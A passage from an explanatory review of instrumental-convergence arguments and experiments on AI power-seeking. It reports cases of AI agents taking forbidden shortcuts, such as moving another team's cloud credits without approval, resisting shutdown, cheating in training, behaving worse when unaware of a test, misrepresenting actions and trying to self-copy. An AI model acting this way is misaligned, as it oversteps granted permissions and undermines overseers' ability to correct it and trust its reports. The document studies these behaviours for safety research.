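The other bias is towards choices that allow more choices later, which agrees with Turner's early results about candy, chocolate and hugs. It appears whether Sia commits herself to a whole plan at the start or predicts what she will do at each later step and works backwards. But having more choices isn't the same as staying alive, as Gallow shows with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With at most two rounds, she has three plans:

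| Plan | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Take the safe option at once | Safe at the start: certain |
| Play once, then take the safe option | Dead in round one: 1/6; safe after one round: 5/6 |
| Play twice | Dead in round one: 1/6; dead in round two: 5/36; alive after two rounds: 25/36 |

If each plan is equally likely to be the best, Sia plays in the first round two times out of three. Playing leaves more to chance, which lowers the figure slightly, to about 64 per cent if the values of the five outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve. Sia's desires are random, so she has no special reason to dislike dying, and playing gives her a further choice that the safe option doesn't.

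Gallow also argues that eliminating humanity might not leave Sia with more choices. Although people might threaten her existence, thinking agents tend to force decisions on one another, so a future without humans might contain few choices for her. A plan to eliminate humanity would also depend on how people responded, which leaves a lot to chance. Even if the biases did favor such a plan, it might remain very unlikely. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either.

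Gallow concludes that the three biases support Bostrom weakly at best. This follows from his assumptions, but the desires he samples are unlike the goals in the informal argument, such as opening a bakery or calculating digits of π. An agent with one of those goals ranks large families of worlds in a similar way, and more resources usually help it. With more computers, for example, it can usually calculate more digits. Under Gallow's sampling, learning that Sia likes one world with a billion digits tells us nothing about whether she likes a world with two billion. Most desires sampled this way have no pattern that more resources would help satisfy. Bostrom's thesis could therefore be true of most goals that a person could describe in a sentence, even if it is false of random desires. Gallow warns against projecting human desires onto an alien mind, which is good advice if we know nothing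 about the mind's origins, but developers do choose what they train their systems to do.

### Decision trees and four kinds of power

In June 2025 Tarsney tried to state the case for power as a convergent goal more generally than Turner had. He uses decision trees instead of Markov decision processes. At some points in a tree the agent chooses a branch, at others the branch is random with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in an outcome. The agent assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and maximizes expected utility, with no rewards along the way and no discount rate.

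Once the agent has a strategy for the rest of the tree, each outcome has a definite probability. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. Every branch offers a set of lotteries, and the agent takes the branch containing the lottery it values most. An agent has more power, in his sense, when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

Like Gallow, he imagines an agent with random goals, but he assumes less about how likely different goals are. He requires only that a distribution over utility functions be:

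- *symmetric*, so that swapping utilities between outcomes never produces a more likely or less likely utility function (the same idea as rearranging rewards within an orbit);
- *regular*, so that every region of possible utility functions has some probability;
- *almost surely non-uniform*, so that the agent is practically certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes.

He then defines three grades of convergence for a choice between two branches. A ranking of branches is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked branch, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. This has to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Tarsney tests four ways of ranking branches by power:

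| Notion of power | One branch gives more power than another if | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers all the other's lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | it also offers every small change to each of those lotteries | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | it meets the test for inclusion once we relabel the other's outcomes | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority | it meets the test for interiority once we relabel the other's outcomes | Strict |

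Interiority leads to absolute convergence because an agent that isn't indifferent can always gain by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

Permuted inclusion is closest to Turner's idea of one set of options containing a copy of another, but it isn't strict, because an additional option may be of no use. In one of Tarsney's trees, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first of these is the upper lottery with the first two probabilities swapped, so the lower branch has a copy plus an extra option. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference, which is equally likely, goes down.

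The first two notions give some support to the items that Gallow couldn't recover. A dead agent can do nothing, so if it could get the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival offers everything that death does, and usually more. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power might help with any goal at all, which would satisfy the test for interiority, though Tarsney admits that this takes quite a bit of idealization.

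Gallow had warned that such results come too easily. If power means being able to do things without giving anything up, it is never a disadvantage, but the same is true of any ability gained that way, such as being able to dance the Macarena. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary, but replies that they also have consequences for behavior, since an agent will take some risk to gain power in the sense of interiority. If its present position is worth 0.80, the more powerful one 0.81 and failure 0, it will accept a risk of failure of up to about 1 per cent. This does little to answer Thorstad's question of degree, because the theorem sets no minimum for the risk an agent would accept.

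Real choices rarely meet any of the four tests, because nearly every act closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all branches can be convergent even in the weak sense. A tree with three outcomes is enough to see why. On one branch the agent can veto an outcome, and each of the other two then has a probability of 1/2. On the other it can boost an outcome, which then has a probability of 3/5, while the other two have 1/5 each. The table gives the expected utility of each branch for two kinds of agent:

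| Utilities of the three outcomes | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Under Tarsney's three conditions, nearly all agents could be easy to please, or nearly all could be hard to please. Any ranking of the two branches, including a tie, makes a false prediction for some distribution.

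The comparison becomes possible with more information about the agent's goals. If the three utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent chooses the veto two times out of three, because the veto is better whenever the middle outcome's utility is more than a third of the way from the worst to the best.

An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so it doesn't have to choose between vetoing and boosting, and no position is worth more to it, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, which is why Tarsney finds instrumental convergence more predictive when agents have a good chance of getting it. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 and failure 0. An agent whose prospects are otherwise worth 0.3 would accept up to a 70 per cent risk of failure for the chance of absolute power, while one whose prospects are worth 0.95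 would accept at most 5 per cent. An agent's incentive to seek power therefore depends on how well it expects to do without it as well as on how much power is available.

The result supports arguments like Carlsmith's less strongly in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power. Tarsney adds that pursuing power in such a world is risky and rules out some attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life.

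Tarsney also leaves open whether an agent that gains power thereby takes it from others. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way, but Tarsney doesn't prove when this happens.

### Where the three disagree

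The theorems of Gallow and Tarsney don't contradict each other. Gallow gets more predictions because he assumes more about how goals are distributed. In the game of roulette, his assumptions make Sia likely to play, but none of Tarsney's four notions ranks the two options, and a different symmetric distribution can reverse Gallow's result. For example, if three of the five outcomes are worth 1 and the other two are worth 0, there are ten ways to assign these values. Taking the safe option at once is better in five, playing is better in four, and they tie in one.

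Tarsney and Gallow also differ over when two outcomes count as the same. For Tarsney, an agent that dies and an agent that lives but does nothing may bring about the same outcome. In Gallow's model these are different worlds, and Sia may prefer either. If outcomes always include the agent's choice, no lottery is available on both branches, so inclusion and interiority never apply. Turner and Ofer had much the same disagreement over whether a model's states could record an agent's actions.

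Which model is better depends on whether the agent cares how things come about, as people often do. Tarsney considers an agent that is averse to seeking power as such, and grants that no goal could then be absolutely convergent. But he thinks that if we know nothing about the agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so agents might still choose the more powerful position more often than not. This reply depends on the assumption that we know nothing about the agent. Developers who train a system to leave decisions to people are trying to make the aversion much more likely than the attraction, and Tarsney does not argue that they would fail.

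The main disagreement is about what the argument for AI risk has to show. Thorstad looks for a reason to think catastrophic power-seeking is likely, and Gallow insists that a bias towards an act doesn't make the act likely. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent has power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about. All three can be right, because a risk can be too small to be the default outcome and still too large to accept. But Tarsney doesn't derive the 50 per cent for any real system, and his theorems, which compare more power with less, don't show that an agent would seek power to the extent that Thorstad's third claim requires.

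Each of them would accept something different as filling the gap. Thorstad wants an argument that real systems will have drastically wrong goals. A system might care far too little about people losing power, or value its other goals so highly that achievable gains outweigh the loss. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea wouldn't be enough. He accepts that training goes wrong, as when an agent meant to keep tomatoes watered learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry ones. But he doesn't think such cases show that faults would grow large enough.

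Gallow asks for empirical work on which desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any. His own results also depend on which decisions an agent faces, and he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to those. Tarsney wants a well-founded distribution over utility functions, and estimates of what an agent would risk by seeking power over humanity and how likely it would be to succeed. These would let researchers calculate how often agents would seek that power. He would also like a formal account of when agents have reason to disempower others. Even if such an account showed that an agent has to take power from people to get what it wants, Thorstad would still ask whether the agent cares about those people enough to leave them alone.

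## What experiments on trained systems say about the theorems' prediction

Gallow asked for evidence about what AI systems will want, and experiments are one way to get it. The theorems are mathematical, so experiments can't refute them. But Turner and colleagues also expected learned policies to behave much like optimal ones, and researchers can test that by training systems and observing what they do.

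### What would count as a test

The most direct test would keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. A researcher could train 100 agents on each of the six arrangements of utilities in the Pac-Man example and count the survivors. If every agent found its best ending, 400 of the 600 would survive and 200 would die. If 550 survived instead, at least 150 of them would have survived even though death had a higher utility for them, so their goals couldn't explain their survival. If only 250 survived, death might be the easiest ending to find.

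The researcher would also need a comparison environment in which both sides of the choice offer the same number of options. If most agents still survived there, the number of options couldn't be the reason. We also have to be able to tell which side gives the agent more power. Tarsney showed that this isn't always possible without knowing the agent's goals, so a test should use a clear case, such as a choice between shutdown and a group of rooms.

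One system that resists shutdown in one setting is much weaker evidence. It may be imitating stories about AI or misreading its instructions, and its behavior doesn't show how systems with other goals would behave. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming AI, blurs the distinction between one system's goal and an average over possible goals. It explains the worry by saying that gathering power maximizes return averaged over all possible reward functions. POWER roughly measures that average, but an agent with one goal has no reason to maximize it.

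### Two agents in a maze

In *Instrumental Convergence: Scale and Physical Interactions*, Harris and Suo (2022) drew reward functions at random, computed the best policy for each, and averaged the results to get the POWER of every position in a small grid world. In a maze of 31 cells, a very short-sighted agent has the most POWER at junctions. A far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99) has the most at a few cells near the middle of the maze, from which no other cell is far away. Neighboring cells differ by at most 0.01 at this γ, because the agent can step back and forth between them and Turner and colleagues proved a bound on the difference for reversible moves.

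Harris and Suo then put two agents in the maze, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The human learns first, without taking the AI into account, and never changes its behavior afterwards. The AI learns the best response to that fixed behavior. The two have unrelated goals. For every combination of positions (961 if they can share a cell), Harris and Suo computed how much POWER each agent had, and then the correlation between the two:

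| How much the agents care about the future | They can share a cell | They can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Very little (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| A great deal (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so positions that are good for the AI tend to be bad for the human. Forbidding the agents from sharing a cell has opposite effects in the two rows. Short-sighted agents block each other's way when they stand next to each other, so both lose POWER and share an interest in staying apart. A far-sighted AI can use the rule to trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and it has the most POWER in positions where it can do this. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

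These calculations bear on Turner's conjecture that far-sighted agents gain power at others' expense, which his theorems didn't cover. But the competition depends partly on how Harris and Suo assigned rewards. Each agent's reward depends on where both agents are, so the human's prospects change whenever the AI moves, even if the two never get in each other's way. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position and the two could share cells, each agent's POWER would also depend only on its own position, and the correlation over all 961 combinations of positions would be zero.

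In their summary of the sequence, Harris and Suo called their results "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". They varied the goals, as a good test should, but every policy the AI follows is optimal by construction. They therefore explored what the theory implies in cases nobody had worked out by hand, but their experiments can't show whether an imperfect learner would find the corridor trick. Harris and Suo acknowledged that they had a handful of examples rather than a systematic study.

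### Reinforcement learning and instrumental behavior in language models

A language model's goals are harder to vary than the rewards in a maze. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan et al., 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, an early benchmark that measured how agents trade off reward against ethical behavior in text games. Each game has its own story and objectives, so the goal and the environment change together.

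*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 scenarios fall into six categories, including evading shutdown, self-copying and pretending to be aligned. A second language model judges whether each answer shows the behavior being tested.

In October 2026, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the same scenarios to follow one model through its training. They chose OLMo-3-7B-Think because its developers had released copies from many stages. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Alparslan and colleagues also tested a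 larger model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, at two of these stages. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the judge found instrumental behavior:

| Stage of training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% | 35.5% |
| After learning from pairs of answers | 38.2% | not tested |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | not tested |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | not tested |
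| Final model | 11.8% | 22.4% |

Testing the smaller model only at step 200 would have suggested that reinforcement learning makes models seek power, while testing only the final version would have suggested the opposite. The fall is better established than the rise. Between the first row and the last, the smaller model stopped showing the behavior in 13 scenarios and started showing it in three, and the larger model changed in the same direction. Two judges agreed on 88 per cent of the final model's answers but on only 55 per cent of the answers at step 200, which is close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

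Alparslan and colleagues report that harmful wording in some scenarios doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Another possible cause is the limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) on each answer. If the model reasons longer late in training, more of its answers would break off before they reach a plan, and the judge would have less to flag.

The result counts against a simple reading of Turner and Tadepalli's speculation that better training makes power-seeking more likely. A defender can reply that resources and survival don't help a model solve a mathematics problem, so there was no reason to expect this kind of training to encourage seeking either. Alparslan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Their study varied the amount of training but not the goals, and the models only wrote about what they would do.

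### Agents with a forbidden shortcut

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested what agents do when they can act, by building seven office-like tasks on simulated computers. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbid. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of money. The agent can cut costs and ask for a bigger budget, or it can take credits from another team without approval. Ten language models each worked through eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the computer, so the main results didn't depend on a judge's reading of the agent's words.

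Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Eighteen of these were in versions that permitted it. In the basic version, which forbade the shortcut but left the official procedure open, they took it in 4 of 210 runs. The versions differ from one another in one respect at a time:

| Difference between two versions | Change in the share of runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| The official procedure can't complete the task | +15.7 points |
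| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| The rules are vague about the shortcut | +4.8 points |
| The task is of critical importance | no change |
| The rules permit the shortcut, but it no longer helps | −7.6 points, compared with a permitted shortcut that helps |

The last row comes closest to testing for instrumental reasoning. When the shortcut was permitted, agents took it in 17 of 210 runs where it was useful and in one run where it was useless. An agent that liked extra resources in general would have had little reason to stop taking it when it didn't help. The first row is also consistent with instrumental reasoning, since agents broke the rules most often when nothing else would finish the job. In most cases they had tried the official procedure first.

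But the models didn't converge. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. In the version of the budget task with no official solution, GLM-5.1 moved another team's credits and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Both had the same instruction and the same incentive, so the difference must come from the models themselves, presumably from how their developers trained them. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4, and so did giving the agents an approved way to report that they were stuck.

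Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. They also warn that the rates might not carry over to real work, where tasks last longer and mistakes have consequences. Only 11 transcripts clearly showed a model suspecting a test, but a model could suspect one without mentioning it. The experiment also varied the agents' circumstances much more than their goals. One could test the theorems' prediction more closely by keeping the cloud account the same and giving agents dozens of different jobs in it, including some for which extra credits are useless.

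### Resistance to shutdown

Reports of models resisting shutdown are harder to interpret. In one experiment, researchers gave models a series of mathematics problems and, partway through, told them to let themselves be shut down. According to *Lessons from a Chimp*, the models sometimes prevented the shutdown even when explicitly told not to. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe the rates of resistance in such experiments as high, but cite a later analysis by Rajamanoharan and Nanda that attributes much of the resistance to ambiguous instructions. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this criticism and looks instead for logical inconsistencies in how models decide.

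A model told to finish a set of math problems and to accept shutdown can't always do both. If it resists shutdown to finish the problems, it may have misjudged which instruction people cared about more. A defender of instrumental convergence could answer that it resists for the same reason as Russell's coffee robot, which can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Telling the model that the shutdown instruction takes priority helps to separate these explanations. If the resistance then disappears, it probably came from a misunderstanding, or at least wasn't strong enough to outweigh a plain instruction. If it continues, it needs another explanation, which could still be role-play or poor instruction-following.

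### Amodei's objection and the concern he keeps

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay called *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He rejects both the view that training AI systems to obey keeps them from becoming dangerous and the view that they will inevitably seek power. The usual argument for the second view, as he presents it, is that developers train a system on many kinds of tasks, gaining power helps with most of them, and the system learns to seek power generally and carries the habit into the real world. This is closer to Ngo and colleagues' argument about training than to anything Turner proved.

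Amodei objects that people mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He thinks the argument rests on a hidden assumption that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal and works out everything else as a means to it. According to Amodei, Anthropic's research suggests that models pick up a wide range of humanlike personas from the text they learn from, and that later training seems to select among these personas more than it installs a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone.

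This is a good objection to anyone who claims that disaster is certain. It has less force against Carlsmith, who did not claim that disaster is certain or that systems have a single fixed goal.

Amodei describes a case in which Anthropic trained Claude in environments where cheating was possible, while telling it not to cheat. Claude cheated anyway and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The developers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the environments. The change Amodei describes was to the instructions. If the reward function and everything else stayed the same, nobody could have predicted the result by studying the reward function, let alone by counting rearrangements of it.

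Amodei doesn't think misalignment is probable from first principles, but he still worries about it and considers it a real risk for other reasons. He argues that training produces many strange, unintended behaviors, some of which will be coherent and persistent. Some of those will be harmful, and the harm will be more serious as systems become more capable. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or push a moral idea to an extreme, such as deciding that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. It might also have a power-hungry personality, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than any particular plan.

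In response to people who expect many AI systems to keep one another in check, Amodei points out that AI companies use broadly similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways, and that many systems may derive from a few underlying models. Their faults would then be correlated even if their goals gave them no common reason to seek power. This matters for the case without an intelligence explosion because it is a reason other than instrumental convergence to expect separately built systems to fail together. However, we can't predict from it what the shared fault would be, whereas instrumental convergence at least provides a prediction.

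Critics have called the experiments behind such worries entrapment, because researchers put models in situations where bad behavior is the logical next step. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognize only afterwards. The cheating example came from real training environments. He also warns against relying on good test results. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model internally so that it no longer identified its situation as a test, it behaved worse.

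### The same evidence as confirmation

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, interprets the results of laboratory tests by Anthropic and others as examples of instrumental convergence. Agents in adversarial tests have resisted deactivation and misrepresented their actions, and some have tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin says that such behavior follows once a system pursues a goal, has tools and understands its situation, and that no survival instinct is involved.

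Chin and Amodei would expect different results from some experiments. In the office tasks, the behavior mostly disappeared when it stopped being useful, as it should if incentives explain it. Models with different training also behaved differently under the same incentive, as they should if personas explain the behavior. Both explanations can be partly right. Perhaps an incentive makes a shortcut worth considering, and training determines whether the model takes it.

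Some defenders don't think experiments on current models can settle much. In an online discussion of Amodei's essay, one commenter argued that today's systems don't show strong power-seeking because they aren't yet very powerful. The commenter added that a system that never develops such tendencies won't be capable enough for the most ambitious tasks, and that somebody else will be able to build a stronger system that does develop them. Another participant replied that a programming agent could understand that taking over the world would raise the chance of finishing its software and still just write the code, because training had shaped it to write code and not to maximize the probability that the code exists. The first commenter accepted that such an agent might be possible but thought that competition would favor power-seeking ones.

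A little evidence links instrumental behavior to capability. Alparslan and colleagues found more of it in the larger OLMo model than in the smaller one at both stages they compared. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are far more capable than either, never took the shortcut in the office tasks. The commenter can say that these models are still too weak. To make that a prediction, a defender would have to name in advance the level of ability at which power-seeking should appear even in systems trained against it.
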